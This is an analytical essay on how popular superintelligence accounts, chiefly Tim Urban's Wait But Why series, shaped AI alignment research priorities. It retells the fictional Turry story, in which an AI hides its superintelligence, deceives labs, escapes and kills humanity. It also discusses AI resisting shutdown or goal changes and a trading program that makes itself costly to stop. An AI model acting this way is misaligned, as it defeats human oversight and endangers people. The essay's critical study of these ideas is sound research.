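# How early popular accounts of superintelligence shaped AI alignment research agendas

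## The popular accounts of superintelligence and the question about their influence

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other well-known figures signed an open letter stating that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", a line the physicist Max Tegmark reprinted that October in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). Alignment is difficult because people are bad at writing down what they want, and a highly capable system can do a lot of damage by following badly written instructions exactly.

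A research agenda is a document in which a group says which problems it will work on and why. In most sciences, experiments expose a badly chosen agenda fairly soon. Alignment researchers in 2015 could rely on experiments much less, because the systems that worried them most did not exist. They had to choose problems by reasoning about what those systems would be like, how quickly they would arrive, and whether anyone would get a second attempt after a mistake. If they were wrong about the systems, they could work for years on a problem that never comes up. The error would also spread, because funders read agendas to decide what to pay for and students read them to decide what to learn.

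Around 2014 and 2015, a few accounts of superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, reached a mass audience. Most of them assume an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each gain speeds the next. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days and slow if it lasts decades or more.

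### Tim Urban's staircase

Many people met these ideas through Tim Urban, who writes long essays with stick-figure drawings for his blog, Wait But Why. He published part one of *The AI Revolution* (2015) on 22 January and part two within a fortnight. Urban, an outsider to the subject, explained in his opening note that the post took three weeks because his reading had persuaded him that AI was "by far THE most important topic for our future". Futurist Gerd's *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)* (2015) reproduces the note.

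The central drawing in part two, on Wait But Why, is a staircase of biological intelligence, with animals and humans on the lower steps and machines above them. Urban asks the reader to imagine a machine two steps above us. He calls it "only slightly superintelligent", yet it would be as far above humans as humans are above chimps. A chimp can become familiar with a skyscraper, he writes, but can never understand that humans built it, or that anyone could. A machine near the top would be as far above us as we are above ants. It could spend years trying to teach us the simplest part of what it knows without success.

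Urban thinks a superintelligence's larger advantage would lie in the quality of its thinking rather than its speed, although people who imagine a very clever computer tend to picture a human mind running a million times faster. He returns to the chimp to argue that even with its brain sped up thousands of times and a decade to work, it could not assemble an intricate model with custom tools, which a person can do in a few hours.

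In Urban's account, the machine might need years to climb from the chimp step to the next one, but only hours per step once it is two steps above humans. By the tenth step above humans, it could be "jumping up in four-step leaps every second". Very soon after news of the first human-level machine, people could be sharing the planet with something far above the top of the drawing, "or maybe a million times higher". Urban concludes from this that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do.

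He did warn readers in a footnote that the animals' places on the drawing's staircase rest on no numerical data and are "just a general ballpark to get the concept across". He could have added that the steps have no unit, so no one could measure or forecast a rate of four steps per second.

Part one gives a timetable for the same climb, in a passage that *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quoted within two weeks of its appearance. In it, a computer reaches a four-year-old's understanding of the world after decades of work. Within an hour it produces the theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, and ninety minutes after that it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Urban adds that we have no word for an IQ of 12,952. Both numbers serve to illustrate an unimaginably large gap, and he derives neither in the passage. They are also hard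 to reconcile with each other, because IQ ranks people against other people and can't be multiplied by 170,000.

The same two posts also contain evidence for a slower transition to superintelligence. Urban reports a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom of hundreds of AI experts. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. From these answers, Urban estimated that the typical expert would expect the transition to take about twenty years. He added this to the survey's median date of 2040 for human-level AI and put superintelligence at 2060. Readers would expect a transition of decades from these figures, but one of an afternoon from the posts' drawings. Urban reconciles the two only by citing Bostrom, who he says considers a fast takeoff most likely.

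If takeoff is fast, a superintelligence that arrives even a few days before any rival would have enough time to pull far ahead and permanently suppress every competitor. Bostrom calls a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage, and the resulting sole ruler a singleton. Urban concludes that humanity will probably have "one and only one shot to get this right". He allows that a singleton could be good if its makers solve the safety problem in time, because a friendly one could keep watch for dangerous successors.

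Much of part two is optimistic. Urban spends thousands of words on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, and admits that he wants the technology to arrive soon enough to save him from death. He also reports that the surveyed experts gave, on average, a 52% chance to a good or extremely good outcome and a 31% chance to a bad or extremely bad one.

### The story of Turry

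Urban explains the danger with a fictional story. Robotica, a start-up of 15 people, builds Turry, a simple AI with an arm that repeatedly writes the marketing note "We love our customers. ~Robotica" on cards. Turry photographs each note, compares the photo with stored samples and rates it GOOD or BAD. Its one goal is to write and test as many notes as possible, as fast as possible, and to keep finding ways to be more accurate. Turry gets better at the task and then becomes more effective at improving itself.

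Turry asks for a library of casual English to learn slang. The quickest source is the internet, but company policy forbids connecting a self-learning AI to it. Competitors are close behind, and Turry seems far below human level, so the engineers connect it for an hour. A month later everyone in the office chokes to death, and by the end of the day humans are extinct. Turry then covers the Earth with mile-high stacks of notes and launches probes to write more of them on other planets.

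Urban revisits the plot to explain that Turry never turned against anyone. He relies on Bostrom's view that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a machine does not outgrow a silly goal as it becomes more intelligent. He also introduces instrumental goals, which are pursued as a means to something else. Turry cannot write notes if people switch it off or rewrite its goal, and it needs atoms and energy, which people's bodies and their planet contain. Killing everyone serves both needs. By the time Turry made its harmless-looking request, it was already superintelligent and was hiding this. During its hour online, it tricked laboratories into building self-replicating nanobots, which spread across the planet and released a poison gas. Urban takes his labels for these stages, "covert preparation", "escape" and "strike", from Bostrom.

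Better instructions do not obviously help. A machine told to make people happy may wire electrodes into their brains, and one told to make them smile may paralyse their faces. A fixed moral code would permanently preserve present-day ethics. The best attempt Urban found was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, who proposed that the machine should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. Urban was "definitely not" excited to risk humanity's future on a computer's interpretation of that sentence. In the story, the fatal mistake is a goal that programmers wrote down when the system was still weak and harmless.

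### Where the pictures came from

Almost all of these ideas were decades old. The feedback loop goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965 by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human minds far behind. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Urban uses the phrase about the last invention in his closing lines.

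But Good and Urban worried about different things. The abstract of Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, then turns to a theory of how brain cells form working groups. Good's famous passage mentions control as a proviso, while Urban, fifty years later, treated it as the whole problem.

Much of the drama in the popular accounts came from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and a change that might come "in the blink of an eye". He noted that the science-fiction writer Greg Bear had already pictured the main events happening within hours. Vinge complained that Good had not followed his argument to its disturbing conclusion, that such a machine would no more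 be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Urban took the epigraph of part one from Vinge's talk and listed it among his sources.

Two of Vinge's arguments closely resemble Urban's. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight, and Urban makes the same point with a sped-up chimp. Vinge also argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He compared it to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, who over years of their own time would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Urban's Turry gives advice of this kind when it requests a slang library.

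The idea of placing animals, humans and machines on one scale owes most to Yudkowsky. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, describes a diagram he often drew in lectures. It is a line with the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, the last two almost touching, and a long stretch to their right. Everyday experience instead suggests a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky argues that the two have the same brain parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, that they differ at most by minor genetic tweaks, and that a chimp could not tell them apart.

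When Yudkowsky showed the scale at the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein ought to be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had read about planet-sized computer brains at age twelve, but he conceded in the same essay that reasoning from science fiction is a fallacy. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, makes the case for the scale without relying on science fiction. It argues that by almost any objective measure, such as neuron counts or the evolutionary work involved, the gap from mouse to chimp is immense and the gap from an average person to Einstein is trivial, and that forecasters who treat the two gaps as equal will expect AI to linger in the human range.

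In part one, Urban's machine moves along the line in Yudkowsky's diagram, from village idiot to Einstein to superintelligence. The diagram shows only distances between kinds of mind, with no dates or durations. Urban added timing, so his readers get a single impression of both distance and speed. Yudkowsky did expect a fast takeoff and argued for it elsewhere, but the diagram alone cannot establish one, since a short distance can still take a long time to cross.

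Urban's notes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at least six times, and he recommends it as the most rigorous and thorough treatment of the dangers. He takes from it the takeoff speeds, the decisive strategic advantage, the singleton, the stages of Turry's plot and the example of the happiness goal that goes wrong. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for *Futures*, wrote that earlier discussion had mostly stayed in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books, and that Bostrom had substantially raised the standard. In August 2014, before Urban wrote about the book, Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Users shared or liked the message thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*.

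### Two different ants

Ants appear twice in the popular accounts of 2015, and people often conflate the two appearances. The second came from Hawking, who answered questions from the public on Reddit in October. A teacher of AI asked how to deal with students who believed in *Terminator*-style evil robots. Hawking replied, in Tegmark's reprint, that the real risk is competence, not malice. A superintelligent AI will be extremely good at reaching its goals, which puts people in danger if it wants something different from what they want. Hawking pointed out that most people have nothing against ants and don't go out of their way to crush them, but someone in charge of a hydroelectric project will still flood an area that contains an anthill, and "too bad for the ants". UPI (2015) carried the passage on 8 October.

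Urban uses ants to illustrate a gap in understanding. Even if the machine were patient and generous, we could not follow what it told us. The comparison does not imply that the machine would hurt anyone. In Hawking's comparison, an engineer floods an anthill out of indifference. The plan does not take the ants into account, and the engineer would flood the anthill even if the ants could understand hydroelectricity. One can accept either claim and reject the other, since a machine could be comprehensible and still destroy people in its way, or be incomprehensible and treat them well.

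Urban also made the point about indifference, using different images. Turry hates humans no more than a person hates the hair cut off at the barber's or the bacteria an antibiotic kills, and it uses their atoms as a cook uses lettuce. Hawking also believed in a vast gap in intelligence. Answering another question, he said an intelligence explosion could produce machines that exceed us by more than we exceed snails. Both men held both views, which helps explain why the two were later confused. The press added to the confusion. The Independent, in *Stephen Hawking*, quoted his answer about the dam accurately, but under a headline warning that AI could wipe out humanity "when it gets too clever as humans will be like ants". A reader who saw only the headline would learn about the gap in intelligence but miss the point about indifference. The two claims also suggest different research problems.

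### How far the posts travelled

On the day part two came out, Ryan, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with their time and money), reported that part one already had 22,000 shares on social media. He guessed at hundreds of thousands of views and predicted that the series would be "the go-to popular introduction to AI risk" for some years. He thought Bostrom's book was the ideal full-length companion to it. LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, also welcomed the series. The post there, *New, Brief Popular-Level Introduction to AI Risks and Superintelligence*, suggested sharing it with interested friends, and a commenter said that Wait But Why read like "a very friendly, very accessible Less Wrong".

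It soon spread beyond those circles. Kottke's blog had mentioned it by 4 February 2015, and a member of the community site MetaFilter posted it on 12 February as *Anxious Avenue vs. Confident Corner* (2015), a title taken from Urban's names for the pessimists and the optimists. In June the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the open letter, recommended the series in Guan's *Wait But Why* (2015), which called it "a perfect primer for the layperson" and thorough enough for people who already knew something of the topic. A year later Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) shared the series and excerpted the passage with the staircase, the skyscraper and the ants.

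Firm readership figures are harder to find. An undated profile by the Next Big Idea Club gives the blog as a whole an average of more than 1.5 million unique visitors a month and over 300,000 email subscribers. It lists *The Washington Post*, *The Atlantic* and *Time* among the outlets that regularly republished Urban's articles. Knowledge at Wharton counted Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans. The series has also lasted, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers an audio version of its first part among its readings.

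This evidence supports the claim that many people saw the pictures, probably hundreds of thousands and possibly many more. It is much weaker evidence of who they were. Share counts measure clicks, and the future alignment researchers among Urban's readers would be too small a fraction to show up in any traffic figure. The warmest early endorsements came from people who already worried about AI and wanted something to give to their friends.

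### The question

Did these accounts of superintelligence determine which problems newcomers to AI safety treated as central? The answer depends on what "influence" means, because a popular account can affect a research field in three ways, each of which can occur without the others.

Recruitment is the effect of bringing people into the field. For example, someone might read Urban's story about Turry, change degree course and join a safety team, where a supervisor assigns them an unrelated project. Urban would then have added a researcher to the field without adding a problem to its agenda. The natural evidence for recruitment is researchers' own accounts of how they entered the field, though their memories may be unreliable.

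A popular account influences belief when it changes what readers think is true or likely, for instance by convincing them that takeoff will be over in hours or that a superintelligence would be indifferent to us. Most people whose beliefs change this way never do any research. Measuring the effect requires a survey or, better, an experiment that compares people who have read an account with people who have not.

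The central question is whether the picture of superintelligence that researchers absorbed from popular accounts led them to work on some problems and neglect others. The main evidence is the research agendas themselves, along with the reasons researchers gave for their choices.

A similarity between a popular account and a research agenda does not show that one influenced the other. Urban got his material from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had been writing for specialists long before he wrote for a general audience, so a researcher who worried about badly written goals in 2016 could have got the idea from any of the three. Dates help a little, because anything already in researchers' plans before 22 January 2015 did not come from Urban's series.

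## What the staircase, the takeoff in seconds and the ants imply for research

Urban ends his series by asking people to talk about superintelligence and to be very cautious, but he does not tell them what to study. Still, a reader who accepts one of his pictures and wants to help will see some projects as urgent and others as a waste of effort. Choosing a project on the basis of a picture requires further premises, which are often more doubtful than the picture itself.

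### A takeoff in seconds and the single attempt

If a machine went from human level to far beyond it in one afternoon, nobody would have time to study it on the way up, find the flaw and build a better one. Safety measures would have to be ready beforehand, and without such a machine to experiment on, people would have to work them out in theory. Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, gave takeoff speed as an especially clear example of a question whose answer changes which projects are worth doing. In AXRP's podcast episode *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), she said that a fast intelligence explosion might require people to prepare in advance for anything they wanted to happen after it, and that a slower one would be different.

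This reasoning works only if a mistake is permanent. In Urban's account, speed makes it permanent, because the first superintelligence suppresses every rival before anyone can respond. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book, gives a different explanation. Bostrom expects a running machine to resist changes to its final goals, so its makers get one chance to give it the right ones. But the owners of a weak machine that resists correction can switch it off and start again. They lose that second chance only if the machine is already too strong for them when they discover the problem. A fast takeoff makes this more likely because it leaves people less time to notice the resistance while they can still overcome it.

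It also has to be true that weak systems teach us little about strong ones. Luke Muehlhauser, who at the time ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave one reason to think so in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015). He objected to Urban's remark that Turry "turned Unfriendly", writing that, in the usual terminology, a system that becomes dangerous as it grows was unfriendly all along but lacked the power to do harm.

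If Muehlhauser is right, good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence about its goals. That is a serious objection to experiments in which people watch a system for a while and conclude that it is safe. Researchers could still study how a system acquires its goals, or what it does when someone tries to correct it. They might have plenty of time to do so. Takeoff begins at human level by definition, so even a takeoff that lasts seconds can follow decades of weaker machines. In Urban's account, the computer takes decades to reach the level of a four-year-old.

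Theory, meanwhile, has to make progress without any machines to check it against. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a preprint that draws on research into human expertise, gives some reason to worry about this. People who practise without feedback tend to repeat their mistakes. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right and become good at their job, while intelligence analysts often never find out and gain much less from experience. A mathematician who proves a theorem about a future AI can learn whether the proof is valid, but not whether anyone will ever build a machine that fits the assumptions. So even if there is only one attempt and theory is the only way to prepare for it, the theory may not be any good.

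### How fast the climb would be

Bostrom's argument for a quick takeoff starts from a formula, which Brundage cites in reviewing the book:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by how skilfully people or machines apply it. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make further gains. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence increases the effort available for the next one.

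On Urban's staircase, the machine takes "perhaps only hours" to climb a step when it is two steps above humans, and climbs four steps a second when it is ten above. If "hours" means one hour, its speed rises from one step an hour to 14,400 over eight steps. If each step multiplies the speed by the same factor, that factor is about 3.3, the eighth root of 14,400. The first of the eight steps then takes 60 minutes, the second 18, the third five and a half, and the last four together 43 seconds. The whole climb lasts about 86 minutes, close to the 90 minutes in the passage from part one that Kottke quoted, although the two climbs have different starting points and Urban derives neither figure.

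If the speed-up continued at this rate forever, the machine would climb infinitely many steps in under 86 minutes, because each step would take much less time than the one before. No physical process can do that, so the speed-up must fail at some point. Urban gives no reason to expect it to fail above the tenth step rather than below it.

If each step counts as one unit of intelligence, the pace in Bostrom's formula is effort divided by difficulty. The pace rises 3.3 times per step if the machine's effort grows by that factor while difficulty stays the same. If difficulty also rises 3.3 times per step, the machine continues at one step an hour. The table holds effort growth at 3.3 times per step and varies the other assumptions.

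| Time for the first step | Change in difficulty at each step | Time for the eighth step | Whole climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None | 0.8 seconds | 86 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.3 times harder | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| 1 hour | 6.6 times harder | 128 hours | About 11 days |
| 1 year | None | 2 hours | 17 months |

Rising difficulty slows the takeoff less than one might expect. Even when each step is 6.6 times harder than the last, the machine finishes in 11 days, which hardly leaves time for a research programme. The takeoff is this fast mainly because Urban assumes a starting speed of one step an hour, for which he gives no argument. If the first step took a year, people would have twelve months to examine a machine only slightly above them, even if difficulty never rose. Bostrom would call a takeoff of 17 months moderate.

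Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, put the same question in algebra. He writes intelligence as I and assumes that effort grows in a straight line with it, as αI + β, where αI is the machine's own contribution and β is that of outside researchers. If difficulty is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also rises in a straight line with intelligence, the rate of growth levels off at a constant, and there is no explosion. Benthall thinks rising difficulty is plausible because a system would make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one.

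His exponential case also exposes a problem with the drawing, which gives no unit for the steps. If each step multiplies intelligence by a fixed factor, rather than adding a fixed amount, a machine whose intelligence grows exponentially would climb the staircase at a constant pace. Without a unit, nobody can settle whether the growth should be described as an explosion or a steady climb.

Benthall's complaint that Bostrom never mentions difficulty rising with intelligence is not quite fair, because Bostrom expects diminishing returns from better nutrition, drugs and larger organisations. But he argues that difficulty could be low for AI. A project might be missing only one last insight, it could buy much more hardware, and a machine that had learned to read could quickly absorb everything on the internet.

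A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an October 2014 LessWrong discussion of this chapter, was unpersuaded by the example of reading. A human-level machine that reads very fast would presumably have read most of the internet already, while it was still stupid and learning to read. The same objection applies to cheap hardware, which developers would have bought earlier. Someone else defended Bostrom by arguing that a machine that matched humans in the quality of its thinking would already be ahead in speed and memory, and so would be superintelligent at once. This is a good argument that the machine would be ahead of us on the day it reached human quality, but not that its next gains would come within hours. One comment in the discussion calls the chapter's case for a faster takeoff "weak".

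Brundage collected three more objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks with many separate tools, so "there's no one place to improve it", and one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that money spent on a technology predicts how fast it improves. She quickly checked renewable energy, where public funding surged around 1980 while several measures of performance kept rising in nearly straight lines. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that a machine might hit a wall of growing complexity, which may also be why whales and elephants aren't geniuses despite their larger brains.

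Muehlhauser took the intelligence explosion seriously but thought Urban's 90 minutes did not account for how much knowledge comes from interacting with the world, which sometimes means waiting for a slow natural process to finish. He added that even a one-second experiment is slow for a machine that thinks this fast. Benthall similarly argues that a machine can improve its predictions by refining its own calculations only until they are perfect, and can speed them up only to the limit of its hardware. After that it needs more hardware or better data, both of which must come from outside the machine.

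None of this rules out a fast takeoff. Limits to prediction matter only if people are already close to them, and *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites evidence that most people are not. In a forecasting tournament about world events, scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the best amateurs scored 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for other participants. By the end of the second year they had reached 0.07, despite having no special expertise in most of the questions. The preprint concludes that AI systems could plausibly become dominant within days or weeks. Someone planning research in 2015 therefore had reason to take a fast takeoff seriously, but no good way to calculate how likely it was.

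### What the surveyed experts expected

Urban took one set of numbers about speed from a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people and got 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that, and within thirty.

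Urban reported the median estimates, 10% and 75%. The averages were 19% and 62%, and the answers varied widely. Müller and Bostrom interpreted these results as showing a low probability of a fast takeoff but a significant probability of superintelligence within a generation.

Even the 10% chance that experts gave a takeoff within two years overstates support for Urban's picture. Two years is more than 12,000 times as long as his 86 minutes, and it extends well into what Bostrom calls a moderate takeoff. Nobody asked the experts about hours or days, but anyone who answered consistently would have given a takeoff that fast no higher a probability than one within two years.

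The sample leaned towards people who expected rapid progress. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from participants in two Oxford conferences on human-level AI, one organised and one hosted by Müller and Bostrom. That group gave medians of 15% and 90%, while the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave 5% and 50%. Scott Alexander later complained on Slate Star Codex that the survey had oversampled "weird futurist conferences". Muehlhauser told Urban's readers to prefer the most-cited group, whose median date for human-level AI was 2050 rather than 2040. With that group's answers, Urban's calculation puts superintelligence at 2080 (2050 plus thirty years) instead of 2060.

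Muehlhauser also pointed out that fast takeoff was a minority position, as Urban's own second post showed. Urban had made an intelligence explosion sound close by writing that many groups were trying to build AI that could improve on its own. Muehlhauser replied that in 2015 this was true only if it meant ordinary machine learning. He said almost nobody was working directly on the kind of self-improvement an intelligence explosion requires, because it was too far beyond what systems could do.

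Even if the odds of a fast takeoff are only one in ten, there is still a case for working on it. Only work done in advance can help if takeoff is fast, whereas a slow takeoff would give later researchers better systems to study and time to correct earlier mistakes. A small field might therefore give the fast scenario much more than a tenth of its effort. But a reader who has just seen the staircase image is likely to have skipped this argument about where an extra researcher would do the most good under uncertainty, and to have concluded that takeoff will be fast.

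### Intelligence as a single quantity

The staircase, by contrast, suggests that if machines will be as far above us as we are above ants, we can't predict what they will do or keep them contained. Urban draws both conclusions in part two, on Wait But Why. He calls any attempt to contain a superintelligence "laughable", and compares a person who plans to unplug it to a spider that plans to starve a human by withholding its web. Researchers who agreed with him would stop working on containment and off switches and work only on the machine's goals, because nothing else could protect us.

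All this assumes that intelligence is one quantity, so that a system higher up is better at everything that matters. Müller and Bostrom avoided this assumption in their survey. They wrote that it is unclear whether intelligence can be compared along a single dimension, and they asked about professions instead. In *Superintelligence 6*, someone asked how to rank computers on such a scale, for example whether a machine is twice as smart if it computes twice as many square roots, or a fixed amount smarter if it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the treatment of the nature of intelligence the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument.

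Human and machine intelligence may also differ in kind, not just in level. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, notes that people compute far more than they can communicate, while computers can send out results about as fast as they produce them. The review attributes much of what is distinctive in human intelligence, perhaps including emotional intelligence, to this communication bottleneck. If so, a machine without the bottleneck may be unable to outdo us in every respect.

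That does not guarantee safety, since a system could be dangerous without being better at everything. Another participant in the 2014 discussion imagined a stock-trading program that arranges its investments so that stopping it would ruin many powerful institutions, while leaving it alone makes them richer. It would need to be very good at trading and good enough at anticipating the people who might interfere. The program has no obvious place on Urban's staircase, so a researcher who thought only in steps might not look for such a system.

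The conclusion about prediction is too strong even for a machine far more intelligent than us. Someone playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can confidently predict the result. Urban makes this kind of prediction himself. He writes that "there is no way to know" what a superintelligence will do, but then explains that it will protect itself, gather resources and keep its original goal. If those forecasts are unsound, Urban's story about Turry is no more likely than any other, but if they are sound, researchers can study what highly capable systems have reason to do without knowing how they will do it.

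Urban compares people trying to contain a superintelligence to a spider trying to contain a full-grown human. The comparison doesn't apply to a machine half a step above people, or to one that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Guards, monitors and restricted access might hold such a system for a long time, perhaps long enough for people to learn from it. Whether this stage lasts a morning or ten years depends on takeoff speed, so the staircase alone can't show that containment is hopeless. Bostrom did not dismiss containment as quickly as Urban did. According to Reason, he examines two broad approaches, limiting what a machine can do and shaping what it wants.

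### Ants, and goals that someone wrote

In Hawking's analogy, the ants drown because the engineer does not account for them in the plan. The natural remedy is to include them. For AI, this leads to goal specification, the problem of writing down a goal that is safe for a very capable system to pursue.

However, ants did not build or train the engineer. They had no say over what people would want, and they could not test early versions of humanity and discard the ones that were careless about anthills. Bostrom relied on the same difference when his book came out. Announcing the book, Oxford Martin School (2014) described his comparison between animals whose fate depends on humans and humans whose fate would depend on machines, then added that we have one advantage: "we get to make the first move". Urban repeats the point near the end of part two. So the comparison with ants describes the situation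 after people have lost control, but it is a poor guide to the years before that, when the research has to happen.

The comparison has other weaknesses. People kill ants that get in their way but have never tried to exterminate them all, so extinction requires something more than indifference. In Urban's story, that is Turry's unlimited demand for atoms. The slogan that people don't trade with ants is also weak support for the claim that machines would not bargain with us. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) calls the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we could not simply take, "broadly wrong". People can't tell an ant what they want done or agree on a price with it, so they couldn't trade even if ants had a great deal to offer, whereas people and AI systems can already talk to each other.

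The comparison is more useful in reverse. If ants had been able to choose our goals, they would have relied on ants' ideas about food, nests and rival colonies. They might have remembered to forbid stepping on the nest, but they could not have forbidden hydroelectric dams. This is a strong reason to doubt that a list of prohibitions will be enough, because a more capable system will have options that the people who wrote the list never imagined. The reversed comparison also connects Hawking's point about indifference with Urban's point about comprehension, a connection neither of them made.

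Urban explains in one sentence of part two how people would use their first move: an AI's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be". His examples of machines that carry out instructions too literally follow from this view. Brundage quotes a similar example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". In each case, the machine has exactly the goal that somebody gave it, but the goal was badly worded. A researcher who sees the danger this way will look for better wording, or for a proof that no wording is good enough.

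Muehlhauser disputed the sentence as a description of AI in 2015, writing that some programs were goal-driven but most were not. As far as he could tell, Apple's Siri had a long list of rules for responding to different commands and did not try to maximise its usefulness to the phone's owner. He expected goals to matter more as systems became more autonomous. Nobody can write instructions for a Predator drone that cover every combination of take-off point, destination and wind, so the operator gives it a destination and the drone works out the route.

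His correction leaves out a problem in Urban's own story. Turry has a written goal, but she also learns from the ratings that software gives to photographs of her notes. A system that learns this way might pursue the ratings rather than the notes, for instance by repeatedly showing the camera one perfect card. It might also pick up some third aim that happened to earn good ratings during practice. Urban never considers either possibility, because he treats the engineers' sentence as the goal and the ratings as a way to improve her handwriting.

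Developers who train a system instead of programming its motives have to ask whether it learned the goal they intended, even if they worded that goal perfectly. Urban's phrase "whatever we programmed" obscures this question. Training also lets developers convey what they want through examples and corrections, without putting it into words. Whether training makes it easier or harder to give a system the intended goal is a separate dispute.

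### The computer that nobody could hack

Muehlhauser corrected Urban's posts but agreed with them in general. He thanked Urban warmly for explaining that nobody serious was worried about evil machines, and he expected the first human-level systems to be very alien to us. He also thought that progress from human-level AI to superintelligence would come mostly or entirely from self-improvement, although human engineers would do most of the work before then. He thought Urban had made the worried camp sound too optimistic, and wrote that many people in it were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction.

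Muehlhauser ended with his most important clarification, about Urban's imagined developers, who get a system working first and plan to revise its goal for safety later. He suspected that revising the goal would not be enough, because most early designs for human-level AI would be impossible to make reliably safe, whatever their goal.

To explain this, Muehlhauser invented a security expert called Bruce, who has three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack, or the Earth will be destroyed. Bruce says it can't be done, because Microsoft designed Windows to be convenient, compatible and cheap, and nobody can add perfect security at the end. But a few other teams have spent decades on computer systems designed for security from the start, so Bruce abandons Windows, adapts their work and finishes just in time. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI was trying to do the equivalent for AI. It was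 asking how to design a system from the ground up to behave reliably well, even while it rewrote its own code a hundred times. The first answers could assume unlimited computing power, in the hope that they would lead to ideas for practical systems later.

This argument for doing theory first does not depend on a takeoff in seconds. Bruce has three years, and his problem would be much the same with ten, because he can't secure a bad design by patching it. Someone could therefore reject Urban's 90-minute takeoff and still agree with Muehlhauser about what to work on.

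The analogy has its own weakness, however, because the teams that rescue Bruce could build their systems, run them and let people attack them, which MIRI could not do with a superintelligence. It also depends on alignment resembling computer security, where a single flaw can be fatal because an opponent is searching for it. In October 2017, Muehlhauser flagged this as contentious by revising the paragraph that introduces Bruce and adding a footnote about how much people disagreed over the difficulty of alignment. He named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, as relatively optimistic and Yudkowsky as very pessimistic. He called his own models "pretty pessimistic" but gave substantial weight to people who were more hopeful.

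Muehlhauser's reply closes with a job advertisement for highly gifted mathematicians and computer scientists who wanted to work full-time at MIRI on what he presented as the century's most important challenge. He also openly appealed to vanity, saying that so few people had worked on the problem that a newcomer still had a decent chance of contributing to its foundational results. He was inviting people who had just read Urban to do mathematics. An advertisement for engineers to run experiments on existing systems would have fitted his corrections about Siri and slow learning equally well, but it would not have fitted the story of Bruce.

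The table sets out the priorities that each picture encourages when a reader supplies the missing premises without noticing them.

| Picture | Problem made central | Problem made marginal |
|---|---|---|
| The takeoff in seconds | Working out a safe design in theory before the first powerful system exists | Learning from weaker systems and correcting mistakes as they appear |
| The staircase | Choosing the machine's goals in advance, because nothing else will restrain it | Containing, monitoring and measuring systems near human level or with uneven abilities |
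| Hawking's ants | Writing down a goal that takes human welfare into account | Finding out what goals a system actually learns in training |

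## The view that the popular accounts set the research agenda

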